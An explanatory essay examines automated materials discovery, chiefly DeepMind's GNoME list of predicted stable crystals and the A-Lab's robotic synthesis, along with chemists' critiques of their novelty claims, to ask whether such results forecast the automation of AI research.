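# What automated materials discovery shows about the automation of AI research

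## How new materials are predicted, made and checked

Automated materials discovery uses software, and increasingly robots, to find new solid compounds that could serve, for example, as battery electrodes, superconductors or insulating layers for chips. Most of the work concerns inorganic crystals, which are solids in which atoms of metals, oxygen, phosphorus and other elements repeat in a regular pattern. Two results from 2023 made the field widely known. GNoME, a model from Google DeepMind, predicted that 381,000 crystals would be stable, and the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make compounds known mainly from calculations.

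People often cite such results in arguments about AI as a whole. *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (last updated in autumn 2026), by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, includes the "hundreds of thousands of stable crystals" that AI models have found in its case for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work a person can do remotely). The same article forecasts that AI could soon speed up AI research. Companies have also linked the two ideas. Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025) reprints the launch statement of Periodic Labs, whose goal is "to create an AI scientist" and to build autonomous laboratories for it to work in.

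Research is a cycle in which somebody has an idea, tests it, interprets the result and has a better idea. If AI can run the whole cycle in materials science, where a test involves powders and furnaces, it should soon be able to run it in AI research, where a test is a program running on a computer. Better AI would then produce better AI sooner, which forecasters call recursive research acceleration. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on two easily overlooked assumptions. The AI behind the materials results must resemble the AI that would do AI research, and it must run the whole cycle without people doing the difficult parts.

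AI research automation means AI systems designing, running and interpreting the experiments that improve AI systems. One can try to measure it directly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking, among other things, how much of AI companies' research spending goes to capital and how their researchers divide their time, because benchmark scores may not reflect automation in practice. Materials results are much less direct evidence. If they help forecast AI research automation, it is as a leading indicator, a measurement that changes before the thing one wants to predict, and reliably enough to predict it.

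Economists have a method for choosing such measurements. The OECD developed its leading indicators in the 1970s to give early warning of turning points in the economy, and *OECD System of Composite Leading Indicators* (Gyomai and Guidetti, 2012) describes how its statisticians select the data. A candidate series should turn before the economy does, ideally by six to nine months on average and by a fairly constant margin. There must also be an economic reason for the link, because correlation is not enough. New orders meet this condition because a factory receives an order before it makes the goods. Finally, the series should not miss cycles or signal ones that never come.

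Applied to AI, this means that progress in automated materials discovery would have to come before progress in automated AI research, share a cause with it, and predict it reliably. The OECD can test a series against decades of business cycles, but there is no comparable record for AI research, which has never gone through automation before. The argument therefore depends mostly on the shared cause, and the way to look for one is to go through the materials research cycle step by step and see what each step requires.

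### The research cycle

Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, divide research into understanding the literature, forming hypotheses, planning experiments, using tools, carrying out experiments and analysing data. They expect people to remain central to framing problems and to critical judgment. In materials science, a chemist or a program proposes a composition and structure, computes the compound's energy, compares it with the energies of competing compounds, chooses a recipe, heats the powders, identifies the product by X-ray diffraction, judges whether it is new, and measures the property of interest.

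Before 2023, researchers had automated several of these steps separately. Lookman, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Materials Informatics*, describe a long period of trial and error in which a material took 10 to 30 years to get from laboratory to market. Quantum-mechanical calculation of materials' properties spread in the 1990s, though each structure took hours of supercomputer time. In 2011 the US government launched the Materials Genome Initiative, which funded the Materials Project, a large database of computed crystals. In late 2021 a team at the University of Science and Technology of China presented Xiaolai, a robotic chemist with two mobile robots and 19 workstations (江, *AI时代，需要怎样的机器科学家？*, 2026). In January 2022, AIP's *Full automation of research systems for materials science* suggested that full automation "may be on the horizon".

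### Computing whether a crystal is stable

A proposal for a new crystal consists of a composition (which elements, in what ratio) and a structure (where the atoms sit in the unit cell, the smallest repeating block). A quick way to make a proposal is to take a known crystal and swap some of its elements for chemically similar ones.

Density functional theory (DFT) is the standard quantum-mechanical approximation for computing the energy of such an arrangement of atoms. It works with the density of electrons at each point in space, which depends on only three coordinates. A full treatment would have to describe all the electrons jointly, which for a unit cell with 50 electrons means solving for a function of 150 coordinates. However, one term in the DFT energy covers the subtler interactions between electrons, and physicists have only approximate formulas for it. Some of the resulting errors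 are systematic, and the Materials Project's *Glossary of Terms* describes a scheme that corrects for them element by element where enough experimental data exist.

To judge whether a proposed material is stable, researchers compare its energy with the lowest energy the same atoms could reach as other compounds or pure elements. For example, suppose elements A and B each have an energy of 0 in pure form, and their only known compound, AB, has an energy of −1.0 electronvolts (eV) per atom. Four atoms of a proposed compound, A₃B, could instead form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A, with a total energy of 2 × (−1.0) + 2 × 0 = −2.0 eV, or −0.5 eV per atom. If DFT gives A₃B an energy of −0.45 eV per atom, the mixture is lower by 0.05 eV per atom, so A₃B should decompose into AB and A.

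Repeating the calculation for every ratio of A to B and plotting energy against composition gives straight lines from A down to AB and from AB back up to B. These lines are the convex hull. The Materials Project's *Phase Diagrams* explains that stable compounds lie on the hull and unstable ones lie above it. With three elements, such as lithium, iron and oxygen, the hull becomes a surface. A compound's energy above the hull is its vertical distance from the hull, which equals the energy per atom it would release by breaking down into the most stable competitors.

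| Material | Share of B | Energy (eV per atom) | Hull at that share | Energy above the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A₃B (candidate) | 0.25 | −0.45 | −0.50 | 0.05 |
| AB | 0.50 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hull is only as reliable as the list of competing compounds. Suppose the candidate A₃B had come out at −0.55. It would then lie below the old line and become a corner of a new hull. Another compound, A₅B₃, with an energy of −0.76, would have counted as stable before, because the old hull at its composition was at −0.75. With A₃B added, the hull there drops to −0.775. A₅B₃ is now 0.015 above the hull and no longer counts as stable, although its own energy has not changed.

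Errors in DFT can have the same effect. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes an example from the A-Lab. The laboratory repeatedly tried to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆, a lanthanum manganese oxide that calculations put on the hull, but got the simpler oxide LaMnO₃ instead. Chemists have made LaMnO₃ many times, yet DFT places it 0.12 eV per atom above the hull. Lowering its computed energy to correct this would mean that La₅Mn₅O₁₆ was no longer stable. An error of that size is much larger than the margins used in screening. The A-Lab, for example, accepted only targets on the hull or less than 0.01 eV per atom above it.

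### From a stable prediction to a powder

The Materials Project's energies are all for absolute zero. *Energy above hull*, a thread on the project's user forum, explains what this leaves out. At a real temperature, the most stable state is the one with the lowest free energy, which is the energy (strictly, the enthalpy) minus the temperature times the entropy. The hull reflects only the first term, so which of two compounds is more stable can change as a furnace heats up. A compound is called "predicted stable" if it is on or very near the hull in a calculation of this kind, whether or not anyone has made it.

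Synthesizability is a separate property, which a material has if someone can make it by a practical route. To make an oxide or a phosphate, chemists usually grind together simpler powders, called precursors, and heat the mixture for hours until the atoms have migrated between the grains. Two of the powders typically react first and form an intermediate compound. If that compound is very stable, little energy remains to drive the reaction that forms the target material.

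The A-Lab's work on a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉, shows how much the reaction route matters. One route passed through FePO₄ and Ca₃(PO₄)₂, and its final step released only 0.008 eV per atom. The laboratory's software found another route, through CaFe₃P₃O₁₃, whose final step released 0.077 eV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%. Models trained on published syntheses first proposed precursors and temperatures by analogy with similar materials, as a chemist would. When those recipes failed, a second algorithm proposed new ones using computed reaction energies and the reactions the laboratory had already observed.

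Synthesis can also fail for reasons unrelated to the hull. Ammonium phosphate, a common precursor, evaporates above 450 °C unless it reacts with something first, which leaves the mixture in the crucible with the wrong proportions. Some phosphates melt and cool into a glass instead of a crystal. Most of the A-Lab's failures came from slow reactions, for which a chemist would try a longer or hotter firing, or regrind the powder and heat it again. Szymanski and colleagues found no clear correlation between computed stability and success among their targets. All of those targets lay close to the hull, so stability can still be useful as a filter, but the finding suggests that other factors determine whether synthesis succeeds for compounds that pass it.

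Relying on the hull can also rule out materials that exist. Diamond has a higher energy than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it persists because its atoms have no easy path to the lower-energy state.

### Disorder

A DFT calculation starts from a crystal in which every site holds a definite element. Many real crystals are disordered, meaning that two or more elements share the same crystal site and only their proportions are fixed. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a critique of the A-Lab's results by experimental chemists, illustrates this with ordinary salt. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride mix to form Na₁₋ₓKₓCl, where x can be anything from 0 to 1. The chloride ions keep their places, while sodium and potassium share the remaining sites at random.

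Heat favours disorder, so a disordered crystal can be more stable in the furnace than an ordered one that is more stable at absolute zero. If two elements share a set of sites equally, the many possible arrangements contribute an entropy of k ln 2 per site, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,300 kelvin (about 1,000 °C), a normal furnace temperature, this lowers the free energy by about 0.078 eV per shared site. If a quarter of the atoms in a compound sit on such sites, the reduction is about 0.019 eV per atom, nearly twice the margin that the A-Lab allowed its targets.

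The figure is an upper limit, because it assumes that every arrangement has the same energy. Peng and Zhong (2026), in *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials*, explain that the energy of a real crystal depends on which elements are neighbours, so crystals tend to be ordered at low temperatures and disordered at high ones, and many are partly ordered. A crystal can also stay disordered after cooling if its atoms stop moving before they can rearrange.

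Simulations handle this disorder badly. Each atom in a calculation is either sodium or potassium, so representing a mixture requires averaging over many arrangements or using a cruder approximation. Large databases mostly compute one ordered version instead. A screening program can then list the ordered version of a long-known disordered compound as new. Leeman and colleagues found this often among the A-Lab's targets, and also in the small part of GNoME's list that they inspected.

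### Identifying the product by X-ray diffraction

To find out what the furnace has produced, chemists shine X-rays of a single wavelength on the powder and record the angles at which it scatters them strongly. A set of atomic planes a distance d apart gives a peak at the angle θ for which the wavelength equals 2d sin θ. The positions of the peaks therefore depend on the size and shape of the unit cell, and their heights depend on which atoms it contains and where they are. Because each crystal has a characteristic pattern, X-ray diffraction (XRD) is the routine method of identification. NIST, the US standards agency, estimates that materials laboratories use about 20,000 diffractometers every day.

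Researchers usually interpret a diffraction pattern in detail by Rietveld refinement. They guess which crystals are in the sample, and a program calculates the pattern those crystals would produce. It then adjusts the cell sizes, atomic positions and share of each crystal until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. The program does not propose new crystals, so if the right compound is missing from the initial guess, it still returns the best fit it can get from the wrong ones.

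More than one structure can also fit the same pattern well. A powder contains crystals in every orientation, so its diffraction pattern reduces three-dimensional information to a single curve. Ordered and disordered structures are particularly hard to tell apart when their elements have similar numbers of electrons, because atoms scatter X-rays roughly in proportion to that number. Some alloys of two metals in equal parts have one site at the corners of a cube and one at its centre. If each metal occupies its own site, the pattern contains extra peaks. Their strength relative to the main peaks is about the difference in electron numbers divided by the sum, all squared. For iron and aluminium, with 26 and 13 electrons, that is (13/39)², or 11%, which is easy to see. For iron and cobalt, with 26 and 27, it is (1/53)², or 0.04%, which an ordinary powder pattern will not show, so a model with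 the two metals in strict alternation and a model with them placed at random fit the data equally well.

Leeman and colleagues draw some practical rules from this. A structure with lower symmetry has more adjustable numbers and will nearly always fit a little better, so an analyst should prefer the more symmetrical structure unless the fit improves by more than the extra numbers would explain. More importantly, someone who mixes X, Y and Z to make XYZ should check whether XY, XZ, YZ, another known compound such as XY₂Z₄, or leftover starting material could explain the pattern just as well. Elemental analysis helps less than one would expect when the sample is a mixture, because the usual instruments average over everything in it. A careful chemist therefore tries to get a pure sample before claiming anything, which can take longer than making the material in the first place.

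Interpreting the measured curve is the step in the cycle that most resembles judgment. Computing an energy and running a furnace are well-defined tasks, but deciding whether a new compound explains the curve better than three known ones requires wide knowledge of what else could be in the sample and a willingness to accept that the compound may not be new.

### What counts as new

Claims of novelty usually rest on two databases, the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) and the Materials Project. The ICSD, which the German information institute FIZ Karlsruhe maintains, collects structures from the literature. The institute's *About ICSD* calls it an almost exhaustive list of known inorganic structures published since 1913, and its *ICSD News* put the total at 335,032 in spring 2026. Several entries can describe the same compound. An entry also doesn't prove that anyone has made the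 compound, because the institute has spent ten years adding theoretical structures to the experimental ones, according to its *A reason to celebrate* (2026). The Materials Project takes known compounds from the ICSD, adds computed properties such as the energy above the hull, and includes many other compounds that exist only as calculations, which it marks "theoretical". It contains no disordered compounds.

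"New" can then mean at least three different things, and reports of automated discovery do not always keep them apart:

- New to the model's training data. Szymanski and colleagues use the word this way when they call their targets new to the lab: the algorithms that proposed the recipes had not seen them. This is a fair test of the algorithms, and it would be fair even if chemists had known the compound for decades.
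- New to the databases. The compound has no entry in the ICSD, or appears in the Materials Project only as a theoretical one. A program can check this in an instant, but many known compounds are missing from the ICSD, disordered ones especially, and any copy of a database goes out of date. Leeman and colleagues point to three A-Lab products that other chemists had reported between the date of the ICSD copy behind the predictions and the publication of the A-Lab paper.
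- New to science. Nobody has reported the compound anywhere, and it differs from known materials in some way that matters. To establish this, someone has to search the literature and argue the case.

There is no sharp line between a new material and a variant of a known one. Nobody would call Na₁₋ₓKₓCl with x = 0.2 a discovery if the version with x = 0.1 were already known, but adding a small amount of another element to silicon changes its conductivity so much that the electronics industry depends on it. Leeman and colleagues ask that anyone claiming a new material explain how it relates to the known ones. If the only difference is that two elements alternate in the new material but are mixed in the known one, the claimant has to prove that they alternate, and XRD alone may not be enough to do so, as the iron and cobalt example shows.

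### Measuring a useful property

A new, stable crystal may still have no practical use. Its value depends on properties such as how well it conducts ions, at what temperature it becomes superconducting, or how much voltage it withstands. Researchers have to measure these on a reasonably pure sample, because impurities can mask or mimic the effect. DFT can estimate some of these properties in advance, which helps researchers choose what to make. Predicted stable crystals are therefore only candidates, and each later step eliminates some of them.

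## GNoME: DeepMind's list of 381,000 predicted stable crystals

GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) is a set of neural networks that Google DeepMind built to search for stable inorganic crystals. It covers the first steps of the research cycle, up to the stability calculation. The company announced the results in November 2023 in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), which described "the discovery of 2.2 million new crystals" and called it equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. The *Nature* paper *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes the method and gives a more careful account of the numbers.

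### How the pipeline works

DFT calculations are slow, and in earlier searches only about 1% of the crystals that researchers checked with DFT were stable. GNoME uses a fast, approximate prediction to choose likely candidates for DFT.

The candidates come from two sources, and most come from swapping elements in known crystals. Earlier programs also did this, but they used probabilities learned from known compounds, which favour swaps that chemists have already seen many times. Merchant and colleagues removed the penalty on rare and unseen swaps, and kept only formulas that appeared in neither the Materials Project nor the Open Quantum Materials Database, a second large database of computed crystals. They also allowed partial swaps, such as replacing half of the B atoms in A₂B₂O₆ with B′ to make A₂BB′O₆. Crystals of this second kind are common, but replacing every B atom can't produce them.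 Of the 381,000 crystals on the final list, 232,477 (61%) came from a partial swap. Over the whole project, the substitutions produced more than a billion candidates.

The other source starts from a chemical formula without a structure. Chemists usually require that the charges of the ions in a formula add up to zero, but this rule excludes some real compounds, such as Li₁₅Si₄, so Merchant and colleagues loosened it. If a network given only the formula predicts an energy within 0.05 eV per atom of stability, the software generates 100 random but physically sensible arrangements of the atoms. DFT calculations then adjust each arrangement until it settles into a nearby low-energy state. For some formulas, most of the 100 attempts fail to settle, and Merchant and colleagues could not find out why.

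GNoME's networks are graph neural networks. In the version that takes a full structure, each atom is a node, and an edge joins any two atoms less than 4 ångströms apart (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). Each node carries 256 numbers, which initially encode only the atom's element. In each of three to six rounds, every node updates its numbers using messages computed from its neighbours and their distances. A final layer converts the result into a predicted energy for the crystal. The network learns to imitate the energies that DFT calculated for other crystals, and no part of it contains the equations of quantum mechanics.

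When a candidate is made by substitution, the new atoms are larger or smaller than the old ones, and the crystal has not yet adjusted to them. The software therefore tries each candidate at 20 sizes between 80% and 120% of a reference volume and keeps the lowest predicted energy. It also runs ten separately trained networks, takes the median of their predictions, and uses the spread to measure uncertainty. Candidates predicted to be within 0.05 eV per atom of the hull go forward, and only the most promising structure for each formula receives a DFT calculation.

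Merchant and colleagues then trained the next generation of networks on the new DFT energies and used the newly found stable crystals as parents for further substitutions. They ran this cycle six times. The first networks, trained on about 69,000 materials from a 2018 copy of the Materials Project, had an average error of 0.021 eV per atom, which fell to 0.011 eV per atom by the end.

GNoME's biggest improvement was in its hit rate, the share of candidates sent to DFT that turned out to be stable compared with the Materials Project. Merchant and colleagues report this rate only for the first and last rounds. It rose from under 6% to over 80% for candidates with a structure, and from under 3% to 33% for candidates with only a formula, where a hit means that at least one of the 100 random arrangements was stable. The error also fell as a power law in the amount of training data, as it does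 for language models. Merchant and colleagues point out that materials scientists can keep producing more data, since DFT can label as many crystals as their computing resources allow.

The 80% hit rate measures how often DFT agrees with the network's predictions, so it indicates how well GNoME saves computing time. It doesn't measure how many of the crystals a chemist could make. DFT checked every entry on the final list, so the remaining errors come mostly from DFT's own limitations, such as its assumptions of absolute zero and perfectly ordered atoms.

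### What the numbers count

Several different totals appear in accounts of GNoME, and they measure different things.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 2.2 million | Crystals that would be stable if they competed only with previously known compounds |
| 421,000 | All crystals on the hull after the project, old and new |
| 381,000 | GNoME's crystals on the new hull |
| 736 | GNoME crystals that match an experimental structure in the ICSD |
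| 184 | Those of the 736 that experimenters first reported after the project began |

Only about one in six of the 2.2 million new crystals stayed on the hull once it included them all, because they compete with each other as well as with the old ones. They also pushed at least 5,000 older crystals off the hull, and Merchant and colleagues expect future finds to push off some of the new ones.

The blog post does not explain the figure of 800 years, but it was probably derived from other numbers in the post. The post credits computational projects with 28,000 new stable materials over the preceding decade, or 2,800 a year, and 2.2 million divided by 2,800 is 786. That calculation would count all 2.2 million crystals, although the project's own results had already shown most of them to be unstable. Counting only the 381,000 predicted to be stable gives 136 years. The pace outside DeepMind was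 also rising, with the number of stable crystals found by others growing from 35,000 to 48,000 between 2021 and 2023. At that rate, finding 381,000 would take about 60 years. All these estimates are in years of other people's computing, not years of making and measuring compounds in a laboratory.

Merchant and colleagues also claim in *Nature* that GNoME expanded the "stable materials known to humanity" about tenfold. Their baseline is the 20,000 computationally stable structures they count among some 200,000 entries in the ICSD. The other entries include repeats, disordered compounds and compounds that chemists have made even though DFT puts them above the hull. The number of computationally stable structures could therefore grow tenfold while the number of compounds people can obtain grows much less.

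The 736 matches are the strongest evidence that GNoME predicts real crystals. Merchant and colleagues searched the ICSD in January 2023 and found 4,235 of their formulas there. They could read the structures of 4,180 of these, and 736 agreed with GNoME's. According to the paper's methods section, only 184 of the matches date from after the project started, although the blog post presents all 736 as concurrent work by outside laboratories. The other 552 had apparently been known for longer and were missing only from the databases that GNoME started from. They are not new compounds, but they still count as a test because the software found the right structures without having them in its starting data. One of DeepMind's own examples is Mo₅GeB₂, which another team had described as a superconductor in 2021.

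GNoME's structure did not match the experimental entry for the other 3,444 formulas. Merchant and colleagues call their matching conservative, and some mismatches will come from rounded formulas or badly formatted files. Some compounds may also have several structures, and GNoME may have found a different one. But GNoME's structures matched experimental entries far less often than they matched other people's DFT calculations. Of 3,182 compositions that the Materials Project added after GNoME's starting date, 2,202 were also in GNoME's database, and 91% of those had the same structure.

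Merchant and colleagues also repeated some of the calculations with r²SCAN, a version of DFT that is more accurate but takes more computing time. Among the new crystals they tested, 84% of those with two or three elements and 86.8% of those with four stayed stable, compared with about 90% of the Materials Project's own crystals. About one in seven entries may therefore drop out just from switching to r²SCAN.

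### Novelty, credibility and utility

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (April 2024), the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri examined the list in detail. They asked whether its entries were novel (more than a trivial extension of a known compound), credible (possible to make) and useful, and found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three conditions.

They read the first 250 of the 2,047 entries that the Materials Project had put on display, drew 10 entries at random from the full list of 384,870 (the released file is slightly longer than the paper's total), and compared the symmetries of all the entries with those of known crystals. The first sample was deliberately selective and the second was tiny. The symmetry comparison has neither weakness because it covers every entry.

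For each of the 10 random entries, they found a known compound with essentially the same structure, with similar elements in the same places. Chemists had not necessarily made the 10 compounds themselves, since the elements differed. A typical example from the displayed entries is K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂, a potassium neodymium arsenate. The corresponding phosphate has been known since 1976, and the two unit cells differ by only a few per cent in each direction. Arsenates often have the same structures as phosphates, so a chemist could have proposed the formula without a neural network. Merchant and colleagues, by contrast, count more than 45,500 new structural prototypes among their stable crystals, against 8,000 in the Materials Project. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the software registers a new prototype if two similar elements take separate sites in a crystal where they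 would really mix. A chemist would see the same crystal as a known structure with an extra and doubtful detail.

Some entries are hard to believe because they break basic rules of chemistry. TbSmF₃₀ has far more fluorine than its two metals can bind, and its predicted structure has whole fluorine molecules between the metal atoms, a feature not found in any known fluoride. Cheetham and Seshadri suspect that DFT gives inaccurate energies for elements that are normally gases. The search rules may also have contributed, because Merchant and colleagues dropped their initial requirement that partial swaps keep charges balanced in order to get more candidates.

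Many entries also contain elements that hardly anyone can obtain. Cheetham and Seshadri count 18,138 compounds of highly radioactive elements such as promethium, actinium and protactinium. A ton of uranium ore yields less than a milligram of actinium, and its longest-lived isotope has a half-life of about 22 years. Another 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium, bringing the total to 41,667, or 11% of the list. This weakens the claim that DeepMind had multiplied the number of "technologically viable" materials, but anyone using the list can remove these entries in one step.

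The few uses that DeepMind named also have problems. Merchant and colleagues filtered the list for lithium-ion conductors that could serve as solid electrolytes in batteries and found 528 candidates, 25 times as many as an earlier study. According to Cheetham and Seshadri, the proposed compounds contain chemically soft ions such as telluride and iodide, which let lithium move easily but break down at battery voltages, making many such compounds unsuitable as electrolytes. The harder ions, oxide and fluoride, resist breakdown but hold lithium too tightly. A filter for stability and conductivity will keep selecting compounds that break down in batteries unless it also screens for stability at battery voltages.

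### Disorder

The most damaging objection is that some entries differ from known or unremarkable compounds only because similar atoms sit on separate sites. The 14 lanthanides (metals such as terbium, holmium and dysprosium) are so alike chemically that they normally mix at random when they share a crystal, but in GNoME's list each has its own site.

If a chemist heated the right powders to make DyHo₂Rh₉, the product would probably be an ordinary mixed crystal of a known type. Cheetham and Seshadri recognised the predicted compound as the well-known PuNi₃ structure, with dysprosium and holmium on separate sites. Mixing the two metals at random over those sites would lower the free energy by about 0.018 eV per atom at 1,300 kelvin, and an ordered arrangement is unlikely to lower it as much because the elements are so similar. Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁ has the same problem with hafnium and zirconium,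 one of the hardest pairs of elements to tell apart. If they and niobium share their sites, the compound is a variant of Zr₄Ir₂N, which chemists reported in 1967.

Cheetham and Seshadri used symmetry to look for the same fault across the whole list. Separating atoms that would really mix usually makes a crystal less symmetrical, because positions that were equivalent no longer are. Crystallographers sort crystals by symmetry into 230 space groups, and real compounds are concentrated in a few of them. The two most common groups in the ICSD, *Pnma* and *P*2₁/*c*, each account for about 8% of known structures, but they make up 1.6% and 0.7% of GNoME's list. GNoME's four most common groups hold about a third of its entries, and all four lack a centre of symmetry, which is a point through which every atom can be reflected without changing the crystal. Only one of the ICSD's 24 most common groups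 lacks one, and it holds about 1% of structures.

Cheetham and Seshadri considered another explanation, that crystals which are symmetrical when hot may distort as they cool towards absolute zero, but they saw no sign of this in the entries they examined. Their reading fits the way GNoME generates candidates. Partial substitution replaces only some of the atoms of one element, which is how one turns a simple compound into an ordered version of a mixture. This step accounts for 61% of the list and is the most likely to produce crystals that only appear to be new, although some partly substituted crystals, including many A₂BB′O₆ compounds, really are ordered.

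The number of affected entries is harder to determine. Jakob, Walsh, Reuter and Margraf (2026) predict that most entries are prone to disorder. A preprint from April 2026 reports a search for known disordered compounds from which entries in a sample could derive, which found them for only 0.73% of the sample. That figure is a lower bound on the share affected, because the search can find only compounds that somebody has already made and a database has recorded, and the ICSD lacks many disordered compounds. The search misses any entry whose atoms would mix in the furnace but whose disordered version nobody has yet tried to make. A chemist who makes such an entry may get a new composition, but not the structure that GNoME predicted.

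Merchant and colleagues were aware of this difficulty in general terms. Their conclusion lists "configurational entropies", the effect that favours disorder, among the open problems, along with atomic vibrations, competing structures and synthesizability. They nevertheless describe the 381,000 crystals on the list as discoveries in their abstract. Cheetham and Seshadri say that tools to calculate disorder exist but need too much computation to apply on GNoME's scale. They suggest building in some chemical knowledge, for example by treating the lanthanides and yttrium as one group, which would take almost no extra computation.

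### Duplicates

Some of the entries are exact duplicates. Anosova, Kurlin and Senechal (2024), in *The importance of definitions in crystallography*, sorted the 384,398 files they had downloaded by unit cell volume and looked for files whose volumes agreed to all eight decimal places. They found 1,089 pairs, 43 triples and one group of four whose files were identical character by character, 2,311 files in all. A count of 1,224 pairs also circulates. It describes the same finding and already includes the triples and the group of four, because a triple contains three pairs and a group of four contains six (1,089 + 129 + 6 = 1,224).

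Removing the surplus copies would shorten the list by 1,178 entries, about 0.3%. *The Crystal Geomap visualises materials databases in real time* (Widdowson and Kurlin, 2026) reached nearly the same result by a better method. Its program describes each crystal by the distances from every atom to its nearest neighbours, which do not depend on how the file is written. It found 383,737 unique crystals among 384,938, a redundancy of 0.31%. By the same test, 1.13% of the ICSD is redundant.

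That comparison makes GNoME look better than it should, however. *Duplicate Dilemma*, by Johnson, Bruno and colleagues, who work for the Cambridge Structural Database of organic and metal-organic crystals, explains that repeats are normal in a record of experiments. Laboratories measure the same compound at other temperatures or with better instruments, and every published measurement belongs in the record. A computed list of new crystals has no such reason to contain repeats. The Materials Project is a fairer comparison, and Widdowson and Kurlin found three surplus entries there among 178,627.

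Some files, more puzzlingly, agree in every number but name different elements. Ignoring the chemical symbols, Anosova and colleagues found 3,248 files whose cell dimensions and atomic coordinates exactly matched those of another file. One group has nine members, all combinations of terbium, dysprosium, yttrium and holmium with cadmium and ruthenium. Kurlin and colleagues hold that this cannot happen in nature, since replacing an atom with a different one must shift its neighbours at least slightly. It should not happen in a calculation either if DFT relaxed each crystal separately, so the exact matches suggest that some structures went into the list with their parent's geometry. When Anosova and colleagues rounded the numbers to two decimal places, 18,228 files (4.7%) had at least one match, though much of this looser agreement is to be expected because lanthanides are so close in size.

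The strangest case in Anosova (2026), *Thousands of exact duplicates in high-profile structural databases*, is a pair of identical files in which two sodium atoms occupy one position and two more occupy another. This is impossible in a real crystal, and a simple check on the distances between atoms would have caught it. Anosova also reports that 2,454 GNoME entries match an ICSD crystal to within 0.01 Å in geometry. These matches don't show that the entries are known compounds, because the comparison again ignores the elements. For example, the atoms in LiScPdPt are spaced almost exactly like those in HfInCu₂ and MnZnAu₂, which are different compounds. In cubic crystals of this type, a single length fixes the whole geometry, so some entries in a list of 384,000 will match by chance.

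The duplicates barely change the size of the list, but they are evidence of how it was checked. The software generated and calculated candidates very quickly, yet nobody ran a test that would have taken minutes on an ordinary computer.

### DeepMind's reply and the case for a list of candidates

DeepMind has not conceded any of this. Silicon Republic reported that a spokesperson, asked about Cheetham and Seshadri's article, said the company stood by "all claims" in the GNoME paper. Six months after that article, Aykol (2024), one of the paper's authors, still announced more than 400,000 "new stable inorganic materials" in slides.

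GNoME's list is easier to defend as a list of compounds than as a list of materials, and Cheetham and Seshadri offer much of this defence themselves. In their view a compound becomes a material when it shows some useful function, so GNoME proposed many compounds but reported no new materials. But they also argue that most breakthroughs in the field, including high-temperature superconductors and lithium-ion batteries, came from exploring compounds already on record, so a larger record should help. They found the overall compositions credible, including many borides with well-established ratios of metal to boron, and took this as a sign that the approach is sound. One of the 10 random entries, Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈, impressed them as a new composition in a complicated family of alloys. They had found no strikingly novel compounds but expected that the list must contain some.

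The usefulness of such a list depends on how much time a false entry wastes. Someone screening it by computer for layered crystals, for example, loses a few seconds on a false entry, and GNoME raised the number of stable layered candidates from about 1,000 to 52,000. A chemist who tries to make an entry may lose weeks on it, and so needs a short list in a sensible order. The display that Cheetham and Seshadri read was long, and it listed compounds in what they call "a seemingly random walk through the periodic table". Its formulas were also written in ways that make it hard to see how the compounds relate to known ones. Ac(ErB₈)₃, for example, is easier to recognise as AcEr₃(B₆)₄, a member of the familiar hexaboride family.

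The calculations behind the list are useful even if no one can make the crystals on it. Each DFT run records the forces on the atoms as a crystal settles, and Merchant and colleagues used these records to train a second kind of network, an interatomic potential, which simulates how atoms move. Without any training on the materials being tested, it predicted which of 623 compositions would conduct ions extremely well at 1,000 kelvin, in good agreement with far slower DFT simulations. Disorder does little harm here, because the forces calculated for a wrongly ordered crystal are still correct for that arrangement. The potential may prove a more lasting result than the list, though people who cite GNoME are seldom referring to it.

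### Compounds made since

No large test has followed in which laboratories pick entries from the list, try to make them and publish the success rate. The A-Lab used DeepMind's stability data to help choose its targets, but took the targets from the Materials Project. The LessWrong essay *the alphafold moment for materials is not any time soon* states that to its author's knowledge "not a single new material emerged" from GNoME, and that DeepMind has only recently begun to hire for automated laboratories in London. That is one commentator's impression, and it is probably too strong if it means that nobody has made any entry, since chemists unaware of the list keep publishing compounds that are on it, as they did with the 184. Such matches support GNoME's predictions but do not show that the predictions helped anyone.

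A smaller project gives some idea of how few predicted crystals are eventually made. *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) describes how Joseph Montoya of the Toyota Research Institute and colleagues used machine learning to screen oxides with three elements, at a computing cost of about $2.50 per compound identified. They removed candidates with rare or toxic elements, chose six targets, and ended up with one new crystal, an oxide of calcium and ruthenium. In 2025 an international group led from Singapore searched the same class of oxides and found two. Neither project used GNoME's list, and six targets are too few to estimate a success rate, but both continued past the point where GNoME stopped.

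### What GNoME automated and what it left to people

GNoME automated proposing compounds and predicting their energies. DFT calculations were already automatic, and the project linked all three steps into a loop that ran entirely on computers. This worked because DFT returns a clear result for every compound, with no need for anyone to interpret it. Relying on DFT also limited the loop. Each round brought the networks' predictions closer to DFT's, but they could not have learned that dysprosium and holmium mix in a furnace from further rounds, because the data didn't contain that fact.

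People still did the rest of the cycle, starting with deciding which predicted crystals were worth making. They also checked predictions against known compounds, which a chemist using the list would want done beforehand. To trace Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁ back to a compound from 1967, Cheetham and Seshadri had to know which metals resemble each other, guess which formula to search for, and notice that a slightly skewed unit cell was really a cube. They consider this impractical to do by hand for almost 400,000 entries, and call for software that connects predictions to the literature.

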